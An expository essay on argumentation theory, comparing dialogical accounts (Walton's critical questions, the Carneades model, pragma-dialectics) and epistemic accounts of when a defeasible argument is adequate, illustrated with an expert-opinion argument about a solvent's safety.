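# Dialogical and Epistemic Accounts of When a Defeasible Argument Is Adequate

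## Defeasible arguments and the question of adequacy

An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. A defeasible argument supports its conclusion, but further information can remove that support. Most reasoning outside mathematics relies on such arguments. A doctor infers an illness from symptoms, a juror infers guilt from testimony, and either may later have to withdraw the conclusion even though all the premises were true. Because the premises do not guarantee the conclusion, people who rely on a defeasible argument need a standard for when it is adequate, meaning good enough to warrant accepting the conclusion for now.

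Philosophers who study argument disagree about what makes a defeasible argument adequate. On a dialogical account, an argument is adequate if it survives a critic's questions and objections in an exchange with the proponent, who puts the argument forward. Defenders of an epistemic account hold that its premises and evidence must justify belief in the conclusion, which they can do even if nobody has questioned the argument.

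A short argument from a report on workplace chemicals shows where the dialogical and epistemic accounts differ: "Dr Rao, a toxicologist, says solvent X is safe at 5 parts per million; so it is safe at that level." The reader does not know whether a person or an AI system wrote the report. The argument follows the pattern called argument from expert opinion, one of the argumentation schemes (common patterns of defeasible argument) that theorists have catalogued. Logic textbooks long listed this pattern as a fallacy. Walton, Reed and Macagno reply in *Argumentation Schemes* that the courts and everyday life could not do without it, so the task is to tell strong cases from weak ones.

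### Why true premises and good form are not enough

In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. If the premises are also true, the argument is sound, and its conclusion is true. Validity is monotonic, meaning that if premises A and B entail C, then A, B and any further premise D also entail C (*Argument and Argumentation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). So a later discovery can count against a supposedly sound argument only by showing that it was never sound.

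Defeasible support lacks this property. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. On a trip to Australia, the same person sees a black swan. They must give up the conclusion but can keep every premise, because the swans they saw earlier were indeed white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes one way logicians have tried to define this kind of support exactly. On this approach, a conclusion follows defeasibly when it is true in nearly all the models that make the premises true, or in the most normal of them, where a model is roughly a way things could be. Adding a premise can change which models those are, so a conclusion that followed before may no longer follow.

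In the Rao argument, the premises are true, since Rao is a toxicologist and did say that the solvent is safe at that level. The form is also respectable, since it infers a claim from an expert's word. Suppose one reader knows nothing else about the matter, while another knows that Rao has since withdrawn the study behind the statement. Both have the same premises and the same form, but only the first is entitled to accept the conclusion. Adequacy must therefore depend on something beyond true premises and correct form.

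Adding the premise "Whatever a toxicologist says about a solvent is true" would make the argument deductively valid, but it would only move the doubt from the inference to a premise nobody should believe. Johnson (2013), in *Defeasibility from the perspective of informal logic*, makes the same point with a stock example: Tweety is a bird; birds fly; so Tweety flies. If "birds fly" means that all birds fly, the argument is valid, but the premise is false because penguins don't fly. If it means that most birds fly, the argument is defeasible, and the same fact defeats it once we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

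Learning later whether the conclusion is true does not settle whether the argument was adequate either. Biro and Siegel (2006), in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, accept that an excellent argument may have a false conclusion, for instance when a premise that one had good reason to believe is false. If solvent X proves harmful in ten years, a reader who relied on Rao today may still have reasoned well.

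Someone who accepts the premises of a valid deductive argument but refuses its conclusion is being inconsistent. Walton and colleagues observe that the hearer of a defeasible argument may accept its premises and still ask the standard critical questions for its scheme before accepting anything further. They think this challenges the traditional idea that a cogent argument supplies a sufficient reason for its conclusion.

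### Defeaters

The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. In the late 1940s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim that a contract exists can fail in exceptional circumstances even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception, and Pollock developed it into a general theory. Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at the idea independently around 1980 and called it "nonmonotonic logic".

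A defeater is information that removes or reduces an argument's support for its conclusion. Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutter (his "rebutting defeater") is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutter is a reason to doubt that, in the circumstances, the conclusion is true if the premises are. His illustration continues the story of the swans. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalisation from the white ones. Then Simon, whom the reasoner regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutter because it gives the reasoner a reason to stop relying on Herbert but no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

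For the Rao argument, a rebutter might be a study that found liver damage in workers who breathed the solvent at 5 parts per million. An undercutter might be the discovery that Rao had tested a different solvent with a similar name. The liver study would give a reader reason to think the level dangerous, whereas the mix-up would leave the reader with no reason from Rao to think anything about solvent X, and the sensible next step would be to look for other evidence.

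Rebuttal is also mutual, because a reason for a claim and a reason for its denial count against each other. Suppose a second toxicologist, as well qualified as Rao, says the level is unsafe. Pollock considers a case with the same structure, in which two people you trust come into a windowless room, and one says it is raining while the other says it is not. He thinks you should believe neither until you learn more, and he calls this collective defeat.

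Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In the swan case, Simon's argument has no defeater, so it defeats Herbert's, and the original generalisation is justified again. Theorists call this reinstatement. An argument can therefore be adequate despite a good objection, provided that a better objection defeats the first. Counting objections doesn't show whether an argument has been reinstated, which requires following each chain of objections to its end and working back. In cases of collective defeat, the chain has no end.

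Johnson has two complaints about this scheme. The first is that it leaves out the most common criticism of an argument, that a premise is false. Pollock provides only for attacks on the conclusion and on the inference, a gap that Johnson calls "premise blindness". If the report has misquoted Rao, the argument fails without being undercut or rebutted. The complaint seems right as far as it goes. Pollock's two kinds of defeater don't cover false premises, which the broad definition allows for, so a reader has to check separately that Rao said what the report claims.

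The second complaint bears more directly on the dispute between dialogical and epistemic accounts. Johnson holds that defeasibility is a "dialectical property", which emerges in how other people respond to an argument, whereas being deductive is a matter of the argument's structure. The swan example is hard to reconcile with this view, because the traveller in Australia loses the conclusion on seeing a black swan even if nobody else is present. Pollock's theory also works out which conclusions stand from a single reasoner's arguments. Still, other people are the usual source of defeaters. Pollock's vocabulary is compatible with both ways of studying defeat that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes: as part of how one person extends their knowledge, and as a relation between arguments in a dispute.

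### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

The most widely used test for arguments in ordinary language asks whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. It comes from informal logic, a branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments without first translating them into formal symbols. Hitchcock (2014) recounts in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation* that Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair began in the mid-1970s by classifying mistakes as problematic premises, irrelevant reasons or hasty conclusions. They then restated each mistake as a criterion for good arguments, and published the criteria in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. Trudy Govier's textbook has a close variant, with "good grounds" in place of sufficiency.

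In Rao's case, the test is whether it is acceptable that Rao is a toxicologist and made the statement, whether such a statement bears on the solvent's safety, and whether one expert's word is enough. These are standards for judging the argument from outside, and Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, warns against adding them to the argument as premises. Adding "Dr Rao's statement is sufficient evidence" to the report would not strengthen the argument, because that sentence would also need assessing, as would any sentence added to support it, without end.

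Both camps can accept the wording of the test, but "acceptable" may mean either that somebody accepts the premise or that the premise deserves acceptance. Hitchcock sets out the range of opinion. Charles Hamblin required only that the person addressed accept the premise. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the pragma-dialectical school in Amsterdam, required both parties to accept it. Blair wants the premise to be reasonable to accept, and Johnson wants it to be true as well. Govier's criterion, which Allen (2013) examines, is that it be reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premise. Derek Allen had earlier proposed, in a 1998 paper, that truth and acceptability are both proper criteria, each for a different sense of "good argument".

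The two camps disagree about "sufficient" in the same way. Two factory managers might disagree about solvent X but agree that a qualified toxicologist's word will decide it. If sufficiency is whatever standard the parties share, Rao's statement is sufficient. An epistemic theorist will say that the managers' agreement adds no evidence, and will ask how much one toxicologist's statement raises the probability that the level is safe. Blair made this objection to van Eemeren and Grootendorst in 1991, arguing that if sufficiency depends on what participants freely agree on, some demonstrably weak arguments will count as sufficient and some demonstrably strong ones will not. His own answer, which has elements of both accounts, was to use the standards of the relevant intellectual community, provided those standards had themselves withstood argument.

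The required amount of support also depends on what is at stake. Hitchcock's example is the common law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction but only a balance of probabilities in a civil case. Similarly, one expert's word might be enough for choosing between two brands of paint thinner but fall well short for setting an exposure limit in a factory. Looking back after thirty years in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair came to regard acceptability and sufficiency largely as placeholders whose content depends on how an argument is used. Persuading someone requires premises that person accepts, while justifying a belief requires premises that are worth accepting. Blair thinks both uses are legitimate, but someone setting the exposure limit still needs to know which standard applies.

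### The propositions, the act and the exchange

Part of the dispute comes from the word "argument". Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, distinguishes several things the word can mean: an abstract set of propositions, some of which support another; the act of putting those propositions forward on a particular occasion; and an exchange in which people give each other reasons and answer them, which can last for weeks. In the Rao case, the propositions are the same whether they appear in a report or on a whiteboard. The act is writing that passage of the report. An exchange would begin only if a reader wrote back to ask, say, who had paid for Rao's research, and somebody replied.

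Each of these can be good or bad in its own way. Two people may conduct a patient and fair exchange about an argument whose premises barely support its conclusion, and a strong argument may persuade nobody because the audience is obtuse or the room is noisy. Biro and Siegel rely heavily on the fact that "He succeeded in persuading by using a bad argument" makes sense. They argue that it could not make sense if success in persuading were what made an argument good.

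Biro and Siegel also use the distinction to judge arguers and arguments separately. In David Sanford's example, which they borrow, a club's bylaw admits only people who attended the University of Texas. Somebody who has never heard of the bylaw asks each member, including Twardowski, where they studied and concludes that all the members attended Texas. He then argues that Twardowski, being a member, attended Texas. The arguer may have reasoned in a circle, but Biro and Siegel hold that the argument is not circular, because the bylaw offers a way to know the premise without first knowing about Twardowski. Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong disagree, and think that the beliefs of the people using an argument can determine whether it begs the question. On Biro and Siegel's view, a careless author who never read Rao's work could still have written an adequate argument, if the grounds for its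 premises can be found.

Still, a list of propositions is not adequate or inadequate by itself. Biro and Siegel say that an argument can yield knowledge or reasonable belief only in some context of use. The example of Rao's two readers shows why. Both consider the same propositions, but only one knows about the withdrawn study, so they have different evidence bases, the bodies of information against which they assess those propositions.

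Siegel thinks that much of the conflict disappears once theorists say which sense of "argument" they mean. On his reading, pragma-dialectics is largely right about exchanges but goes wrong when its defenders apply the same verdicts to propositions. Van Eemeren has replied to such criticism that his theory is about using argument to convince others through reasonable discussion, and is not a general theory of argument or proof. The dispute remains despite this difference in scope, because both sides aim to say when a standpoint is acceptable on reasonable grounds, and a well-run exchange can end in agreement on a claim that the evidence does not support.

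Someone who takes the dialogical view questions the report's author, or whoever will answer for the report, about such things as whether solvents are Rao's field and whether other toxicologists agree, and accepts the conclusion as long as the answers hold up. On the epistemic view, one starts with the evidence and asks what reason there is to believe that Rao said this, that Rao is reliable about solvents, and that nothing else known about solvent X counts against the conclusion. These questions matter even if no critic has raised them.

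Does a defeasible argument become adequate by withstanding questions, or do its premises and evidence make it adequate before anyone asks? If an AI system wrote the report and nobody can answer questions about it, which of the two can a reader still check?

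## Adequacy as surviving critical questions

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton developed one of the most widely used versions of the dialogical account. In his view, an argument that follows a recognised scheme and has acceptable premises creates a presumption, so the hearer should either accept the conclusion for now or find something wrong with the argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the points where arguments of that kind tend to fail. A critic who asks one of these questions suspends the presumption until the proponent answers it adequately.

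### From Hastings to sixty-five schemes

Walton and colleagues credit the method to Arthur Hastings, who set it out in his 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University. For each common pattern of argument, Hastings wrote down the form of the premises and the conclusion. One premise was a rule, which could have exceptions, linking the other premises to the conclusion. He then added a set of critical questions.

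Argument from sign is a simple example. A hiker in Banff sees tracks that look like a bear's and concludes that a bear has passed. The linking rule is that such tracks are generally made by bears. Hastings's critical questions for this scheme are how strongly the sign is correlated with what it is supposed to indicate, and whether another event would better account for it. Pranksters might have made the tracks, but without any hint of that, the hiker can reasonably assume a bear did.

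Other researchers mostly ignored the thesis for years. Walton adopted its format in a 1996 book that analysed about twenty-six schemes, and his 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno lists sixty-five. The number depends on what the schemes are for. The pragma-dialectical school uses three. Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, regards schemes as man-made tools and thinks sixty are too many to be useful and three too few.

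In *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, Walton (2005) explains how the schemes were constructed, a question that Wen Xue-Feng, a doctoral student, had asked him after a 2004 lecture in Guangzhou. Researchers collected real arguments from newspaper editorials and television news, concentrating on the types that textbooks called fallacies, and looked for the structure that the reasonable examples shared. The critical questions came from the same work and record how arguments of each type go wrong.

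### The Rao argument under questioning

The scheme for argument from expert opinion has two premises: that a source is an expert in the field to which some claim belongs, and that the source asserts the claim. The conclusion is that the claim is true or, in more cautious versions, that one may plausibly take it to be true. Walton attaches six questions:

1. Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
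2. Field: is the source an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
3. Opinion: what did the source say that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does the source's statement rest on evidence?

The opinion question matters more than it seems to, because writers paraphrase. If Dr Rao actually said that healthy adults showed no symptoms after eight hours at 5 parts per million, then "solvent X is safe at that level" is a much stronger claim.

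Suppose a factory's safety officer reads the argument and can write to the report's author. She accepts that Rao is a toxicologist and made the statement, so there is now a presumption that the level is safe. She then asks the backup evidence question. Until the author answers, the argument carries no weight, although she has learned nothing new about the solvent and has not shown that the level is dangerous. The author replies that Rao exposed rats to the solvent for two years and found no harm at 5 parts per million, which restores the presumption. Next she asks whether other toxicologists agree. The argument survives again if the author can point to an independent review that arrives at the same limit. Otherwise it defaults, and the officer no longer has a reason to accept the conclusion, though she would still need an argument of her own to claim that the level is unsafe.

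An unanswered question therefore works much like one of Pollock's undercutters. The six questions also cover the false premises that Johnson found missing from Pollock's scheme. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, match each question to the test that premises be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The field and opinion questions check whether the premises are acceptable. The questions about expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence check for undercutters that would make the premises insufficient. The consistency question can reveal either kind of defeater, since disagreement among experts casts doubt on Rao and may also be a reason to think the level unsafe. On this reading, critical questions apply the general test to one kind of argument, and people who reject the dialogical account can use them too.

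### What gives a presumption its force

In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), Blair pointed out that a list of argument patterns found in newspapers does not explain why anyone should be bound by them. That people argue in a certain way does not show that their premises warrant their conclusions, and Blair found nothing in Walton's 1996 book that supplies the missing justification.

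Blair later proposed an answer, which Godden and Walton largely accept. A reader may grant that Rao is an expert and said what the report claims, agree that experts are normally right about such things, and know of nothing unusual in this case. If he still denies that the conclusion is plausible, he must be assuming some exception for which he has no evidence. He is then preferring the less plausible view to the more plausible one, which is a kind of inconsistency, though a milder one than accepting the premises of a valid argument and denying its conclusion.

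Robert Pinto objected that schemes can't be what makes good arguments good, because some arguments fit a scheme and never create a presumption, for instance when a premise is false. Godden and Walton reply that valid deductive forms are in the same position, since an argument with false premises can have a valid form. With this reply they defend schemes as a standard worth having, but they also concede Pinto's main point, because someone still has to judge whether the scheme suits the occasion and whether this use of it is sound.

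*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton 2014) discusses two critics who think an argument from expert opinion may also be weak in ordinary cases. David Freedman, in a book on why experts are so often wrong, concluded that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals were mistaken. Moti Mizrahi cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance, and infers that an expert's say-so gives weak support or none. Walton answers that Mizrahi has reduced the scheme to its barest form and refuses to consider any further premises. Walton thinks the sensible response to fallible experts is to question them instead of deciding whether to trust them. He adds that lay people find this hard because an expert's standing makes a challenge look presumptuous, and that a list of standard questions gives them somewhere to start.

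This is good advice, but it only partly answers Mizrahi. If toxicologists who pass all six questions are right much more often than toxicologists in general, questioning turns a weak argument into a strong one. Otherwise, it makes the reader feel careful without making the conclusion any more likely. Whether experts who pass are more reliable is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field and cannot be derived from the scheme.

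Blair, by contrast, thinks Walton makes presumptions sound weaker than they are. His example is taking ibuprofen for his own arthritic knee. His doctor, an expert on such joints, has examined the inside of the knee, prescribed ibuprofen as the standard treatment, and knows of no reason why Blair should avoid it. Blair says there is nothing tentative about the support this gives for taking the drug, even though new information could in principle defeat it. In describing the doctor, Blair has already answered most of Walton's six questions, so the example fits Walton's account rather well. It also shows that a defeasible argument can leave no room for reasonable doubt.

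### Why Walton wants a dialogue

Logicians can prove that a deductive form is valid, and they can similarly justify inductive forms from the axioms of probability. Walton points out that no accepted system justifies argument from expert opinion in this way, and he doubts that form alone could ever be enough.

Walton's example comes from a leading logic textbook, which treats this argument as deductively valid: if he has a good lawyer, he will be acquitted; he has a good lawyer; so he will be acquitted. But the first premise, like "birds fly", is a rule with exceptions, since the other side may have a better lawyer. Walton borrows a defeasible version of the inference from the legal theorist Bart Verheij, which adds a condition: as a rule, if A then B; A holds; no exception is known so far; so B holds for now. The words "so far" tie the inference to a particular moment in an investigation,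 which a truth table cannot represent.

Something other than an argument's form must therefore determine whether people have looked hard enough for exceptions, and who loses if nobody finds evidence either way. For Walton, the dialogue determines both. According to *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988), a dialogue requires two sides, moves made in turn, a record of each side's commitments, rules for changing that record, and a goal. The burden of proof is part of this framework because it sets how strong an argument one side must produce to persuade the other.

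A case about a lost dress shows why the burden of proof matters. A customer says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner's books have no entry for the dress. The judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove the delivery. She could not have won by pointing out that the cleaner had failed to prove that she didn't deliver it. Both arguments have the same form, moving from a lack of proof to a conclusion. The judge's argument is reasonable and the customer's would be a fallacy only because the burden of proof was on her.

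The example makes a good case for burdens, but a weaker one for needing two people. Gordon, Prakken and Walton observe in a footnote to *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007) that proponent and opponent are roles, and one person can fill both by switching between them. The account strictly requires only that somebody ask the questions and that some rule settle who bears the burden when evidence is missing. Blair goes further and doubts whether dialogue is essential to schemes at all, because people draw inferences in private, and any argument they offer others must rest on some possible inference.

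### Does asking a question shift the burden?

Walton at first held that asking an appropriate critical question is enough to shift the burden back to the proponent. Gordon and colleagues call this the shifting burden theory. The alternative, the backup evidence theory, is that a question shifts the burden only once the critic supports it with some evidence.

Neither theory works for every question. If asking a question is enough to suspend an argument, a critic can suspend any expert's testimony just by reading six questions from a list, and can do it again with the next expert. If critics always need evidence to back their questions, the safety officer cannot even insist on hearing what Rao's opinion is based on, because she doesn't have the study that Rao and the report's author have.

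Pinto favoured something close to the backup evidence theory. He described critical questions as signposts pointing a critic to where damaging evidence might lie, and he denied that merely posing one has any force. Godden and Walton agree that questions often work this way, but not always. They distinguish a weak and a strong way of asking. In the weak way, the critic is only probing. For example, someone who plans to reach a goal by a certain means may be asked whether there are other means, and can reply, "None that I can think of. Can you?" This reply restores the presumption, and the critic must then name an alternative. In the strong way, the critic uses the question as an objection and implies that an alternative exists, a claim that needs support like any other.

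Walton had already noticed that a question can contain claims that need proof. In his 1988 paper, a member of parliament asks why the constituents are the targets of "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister answers that the government is doing its best to retrain people, which leaves the description of the cuts unchallenged. The minister should have made the questioner prove that the cuts were savage. Similarly, "Is Rao reliable?" is a request for information, but "Isn't Rao in the manufacturer's pay?" is an accusation, so the report's author may fairly ask for evidence.

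Godden and Walton's distinction deals well with loaded questions, but it lets some proponents answer with too little, because they hold that the critic must show that an answer is unsatisfactory. If the officer asks whether Rao's statement rests on evidence and the author replies "Yes, it does", the author has added nothing she could assess. She should not have to prove the answer inadequate before asking to see the study. How full an answer the author owes seems to depend on the subject of the question as well as the tone in which she asks it.

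Godden and Walton also conclude that critics need not ask every critical question. A critic may have a better line of attack or may want to return to a question later. But for an argument to be acceptable, its proponent must be able to answer the questions if asked. This is a significant concession because it means that an argument nobody has questioned can be adequate, provided the answers are available.

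### Sorting the questions in Carneades

In the Carneades model, the burden of proof depends on what a critical question is about. Gordon and colleagues turn critical questions into extra premises of the argument and sort all the premises into three kinds. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then it needs support. An exception blocks the argument only if somebody supports it.

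The model also keeps track of where each statement stands in the discussion. A participant may have merely stated it or questioned it, and the participants or a judge may have decided to accept or reject it. The kind of premise and the status of its statement together determine the effect on the argument:

| Kind of premise | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only with enough support | Holds only with enough support | Holds | Fails |
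| Assumption | Holds | Holds only with enough support | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Blocks the argument only with enough support | Blocks the argument only with enough support | Blocks the argument | Does not block it |

A statement has "enough support" when the arguments meet its proof standard. Gordon and colleagues define three such standards, and they call an argument defensible when all its ordinary premises and assumptions hold and no exception blocks it.

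- Scintilla of evidence: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: at least one defensible argument supports the statement, and no argument against it is defensible.

Any statement that meets dialectical validity also meets the best-argument standard, and any statement that meets the best-argument standard also meets scintilla of evidence. Whether a statement is acceptable depends on which arguments are defensible. Whether an argument is defensible depends on whether its premises hold, and that may depend on whether other statements are acceptable. Because the model forbids circular chains of argument, the calculation always ends, and Gordon and colleagues prove that it gives exactly one verdict on each statement.

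They sort the six expert-opinion questions as follows:

| Question | Kind of premise | Effect in the Rao argument |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Ordinary premise | The author must support the claim that Rao is an expert on solvents, even if nobody asks |
| Opinion | Ordinary premise | The author must support the claim that Rao said the level is safe, even if nobody asks |
| Expertise | Assumption | Rao counts as credible until a critic asks, and then the author must show it |
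| Backup evidence | Assumption | Rao's statement counts as resting on evidence until a critic asks, and then the author must produce the evidence |
| Trustworthiness | Exception | The critic must show that Rao is unreliable |
| Consistency | Exception | The critic must show that other experts disagree |

This account handles the safety officer's exchange better than either general theory. When she asks what Rao's opinion rests on, the argument stops being defensible until the author supports the answer, and simply saying "Yes" is not enough. When she asks whether Rao is reliable, the argument's status doesn't change until she offers evidence that Rao is unreliable, such as a record of retracted papers.

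Gordon and colleagues explain the sorting by asking who can obtain the evidence. Experts are generally credible and have evidence for what they say, so it is reasonable to assume both until somebody asks. But a critic can prove unreliability with a few instances, whereas no author could prove that there have never been any. Their principle puts the burden on the party with better access to the evidence, and they describe its application as a matter of policy that may vary between fields.

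However, their own principle does not always support their sorting. Suppose the manufacturer of solvent X wrote the report and employs Rao. The company knows what it pays Rao and whether it has held back unwelcome results, while an outside reader has almost no way of finding out. Because the author now has better access to this information, trustworthiness ought to be an assumption, which the author must support on request. Carneades can represent either arrangement, but someone has to choose one before the model can calculate anything.

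### Choosing a proof standard

Whether a statement is acceptable depends on the proof standard as much as on how the critical questions are sorted. Suppose the officer finds a second toxicologist, Dr Lee, who says that 5 parts per million is unsafe, and neither expert's argument has priority. If the standard for "the level is safe" is scintilla of evidence, both the statement and its denial are acceptable, because each has an argument supporting it. Under the best-argument standard neither is acceptable, which agrees with Pollock's advice to believe neither of two equally trusted witnesses. If a later finding gives Rao's argument priority over Lee's, the statement meets the best-argument standard but still fails dialectical validity, which requires that there be no defensible argument against it.

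This assumes that the officer uses Lee's opinion only as an argument against the conclusion. She could also use it to establish the exception that other experts disagree with Rao. If one dissenter is enough to establish that exception, Rao's argument is no longer defensible, and the conclusion fails all three standards unless something else supports it. The amount of disagreement needed to establish the exception can therefore matter more than the standard for the conclusion.

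Gordon and colleagues designed the model with the law in mind, and they illustrate it with an imaginary murder trial in California. The prosecution establishes a killing with malice. The defence calls a witness who says the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, which is enough to raise self-defence under the scintilla standard. In a criminal trial the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defence, so the standard changes, and the claim of self-defence now stands unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. A prosecution witness testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If the two witnesses are equally convincing, self-defence stands and the murder charge fails. In a civil case over the same killing, the defendant would have to do the persuading, and the claim of self-defence would fail on the same testimony.

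An argument can thus be adequate in one proceeding and inadequate in another, although nobody has learned anything new. Defenders of Walton can call this a strength, since people do demand more of an argument when a mistake would be worse. But the Carneades model takes the relative strength of the arguments as given and works out what follows, without helping anyone judge that strength. In the trial, the jury must decide which witness to believe, and in the officer's case somebody must decide whether Rao's study is better than Lee's.

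### Can a list of questions be complete?

Suppose Rao tested a different solvent with a similar name, and neither Rao nor the report's author has noticed. Rao is credible, specialises in solvents, said exactly what the report claims and is honest. Other toxicologists agree because they relied on the same study, and anyone can cite that study. All six questions get favourable answers, yet the argument gives no reason to think that solvent X is safe. A critic would find the mistake only by asking a question that is not on the list, such as which chemical Rao tested.

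Godden and Walton accept that an argument can have good answers to all six critical questions and still not be cogent, because the questions cover only typical failures. A bad answer to any one of them is enough to defeat the argument. This makes the account more believable but less definite, since an argument has to survive every relevant question a critic can think of, and the six are only the most common.

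Blair objected in 1998 that Walton supplies the critical questions without explaining how to decide which ones belong on the list. Christoph Lumer, who holds an epistemic view, has since criticised the questions in more detail. Godden and Walton answer that a question belongs if it tests acceptability, relevance or sufficiency at a point where arguments of that type commonly fail. This criterion gives a reason for including a question, but it doesn't show when the list is long enough.

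Becker suggests a way to check a list of critical questions for omissions. He thinks every critical question either expresses an unstated premise or is a general rule of sensible discussion, such as "clarify vague expressions". An analyst can therefore write out all the premises that would make the argument deductively valid, with a suitably hedged conclusion, and see whether each has a matching question. In Rao's case, one of those premises would be that the study tested solvent X, and the analyst would see at once that the list has no question about it. But the check can't guarantee that the list is complete. Becker says that an everyday argument has indefinitely many reconstructions, and an analyst who has never thought of a mix-up over names may well write "Rao's statement rests on a sound study" and stop there.

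### When may questioning stop?

Even with a complete list of critical questions, a critic would not know when to stop. Each answer invites further questions, such as how large the study was, who checked the measurements, and how reliable that person is. The answers are arguments too, and Ralph Johnson's view that arguers must answer known objections faces a similar regress. Walton raises the problem for his own account, asking how the premises can ever count as evidence for accepting the conclusion if critics can always ask another question. He says he has not fully solved it, but his work contains several partial replies.

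Walton and Godden (2005) propose a weaker standard in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*. They say that the evaluation of a defeasible argument can't be closed for good, but can be closed relative to a specified body of information. An officer who has checked everything in a file may accept the conclusion on that basis and reopen the matter if new information arrives. This works as a standard for provisional acceptance, but it leaves open whether the file contained enough information to act on.

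Walton proposes that an argument stays open to questions until the dialogue reaches its closing stage. He found in case studies that fallacious appeals to authority were typically those in which the proponent cut the questioning short. But as a general answer, the proposal risks being circular. If people may close a dialogue once they have checked enough, they cannot define "enough" as whatever they have checked by the time they close it. Courts and committees avoid this problem because they have deadlines and rules of procedure. Those rules may be bad, however. A committee that gives each argument ten minutes will accept some that it should have questioned for longer.

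The burden of proof is a more promising way to end the questioning. Godden and Walton say that questioning on any point ends when one side cannot meet its burden there. If the author can't say what Rao's opinion rests on, the argument has failed and there is no need to go on. If the author produces the study and the officer can't say what is wrong with it, she has to move on to something else. This removes most of the regress, because a critic who keeps asking "And how do you know that?" eventually has to offer a reason for doubting the answer.

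It does so by letting an argument stand whenever the critic has nothing more to raise, which can happen for many reasons. The officer, for example, may never have heard that Rao withdrew the study. A stricter proof standard will not help her, because the standards in Carneades compare only the arguments that people have put forward. If the author has supported the two ordinary premises and nobody has argued against the conclusion, it meets even dialectical validity, the strictest of the three. An argument that nobody has examined can therefore pass the same test as one that has survived years of criticism.

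A defender of Walton could tighten this account in two ways. A regulator setting an exposure limit could reclassify the assumptions as ordinary premises, so that the author must produce Rao's evidence and credentials without waiting for a question. The regulator could also require critics to ask questions. Walton argued in 2003 that some kinds of dialogue carry a burden of questioning, so a participant who accepts an argument without probing it fails in a duty. Both changes make it harder for an argument that nobody has questioned to count as adequate, but they are rules for conducting a discussion, which Carneades omits by design. Gordon and colleagues leave the roles, the permitted moves and the conditions for ending a discussion to whoever sets up the exchange.

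## Adequacy as agreement reached under rules of discussion

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, pragma-dialectics, provides the rules of discussion that Carneades leaves out. In their view, people argue to resolve a difference of opinion, and a good argument helps them resolve it "on the merits". Two managers could settle a dispute about solvent X by tossing a coin, but they would resolve it only by testing each other's positions and agreeing on the result.

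### The four stages and their rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the ideal form of such an exchange a critical discussion. *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines* (Garssen, 2023) describes it as a point of reference for judging real discussions and divides it into four stages. In the confrontation stage, the report's author says that solvent X is safe at 5 parts per million and the safety officer doubts it. In the opening stage, they agree on who will defend what, on the rules, and on a list of facts and values they both accept. In the argumentation stage, the author offers Rao's statement and the officer questions it. In the concluding stage, they decide together whether the author may keep the claim or must withdraw it.

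Anyone may put forward or question any standpoint, so the author can't dismiss the officer for not being a toxicologist. Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked, a duty that plays much the same role as the burden of proof in Walton's account.

The items on the agreed list are called starting points. Garssen and van Laar (2010) explain in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges* that either party may use a starting point as a premise without supporting it, and neither may challenge it during the discussion, though they can open a separate discussion about it. The officer can therefore ask all of Walton's critical questions if the author argues from Rao's expert opinion, but none of them if both have already listed "the level Rao recommends is safe" as a starting point.

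Another rule governs the step from premises to conclusion. The parties first check whether the reasoning is logically valid as it stands. Everyday reasoning seldom is, so they work out together what the author left unsaid and which argumentation scheme the argument follows. They then ask whether that scheme is admissible for this kind of claim, and use its critical questions to test whether the author has applied it correctly. An argument that 5 parts per million must be safe because a lower limit would close the factory would fail at this point, since a premise about what is desirable can't support a claim of fact.

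The 1984 version of the rules allowed only deductive arguments, so the author would have had to make Rao's argument deductive by adding a premise such as "whatever a toxicologist says about a solvent is true". Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, welcomes the later addition of non-deductive schemes as a substantial improvement, but is surprised that the same revision removed the parties' right to check a premise by observing the facts together.

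At closure, a proponent who has failed to defend a claim from the shared starting points must retract it. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, objects that this can force people to give up claims they have excellent reasons to believe, a situation he calls a "dictatorship of the ignorant". For instance, if the officer refuses to accept any statistics as a starting point, the author may have no way to defend a well-established result.

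### Problem validity and conventional validity

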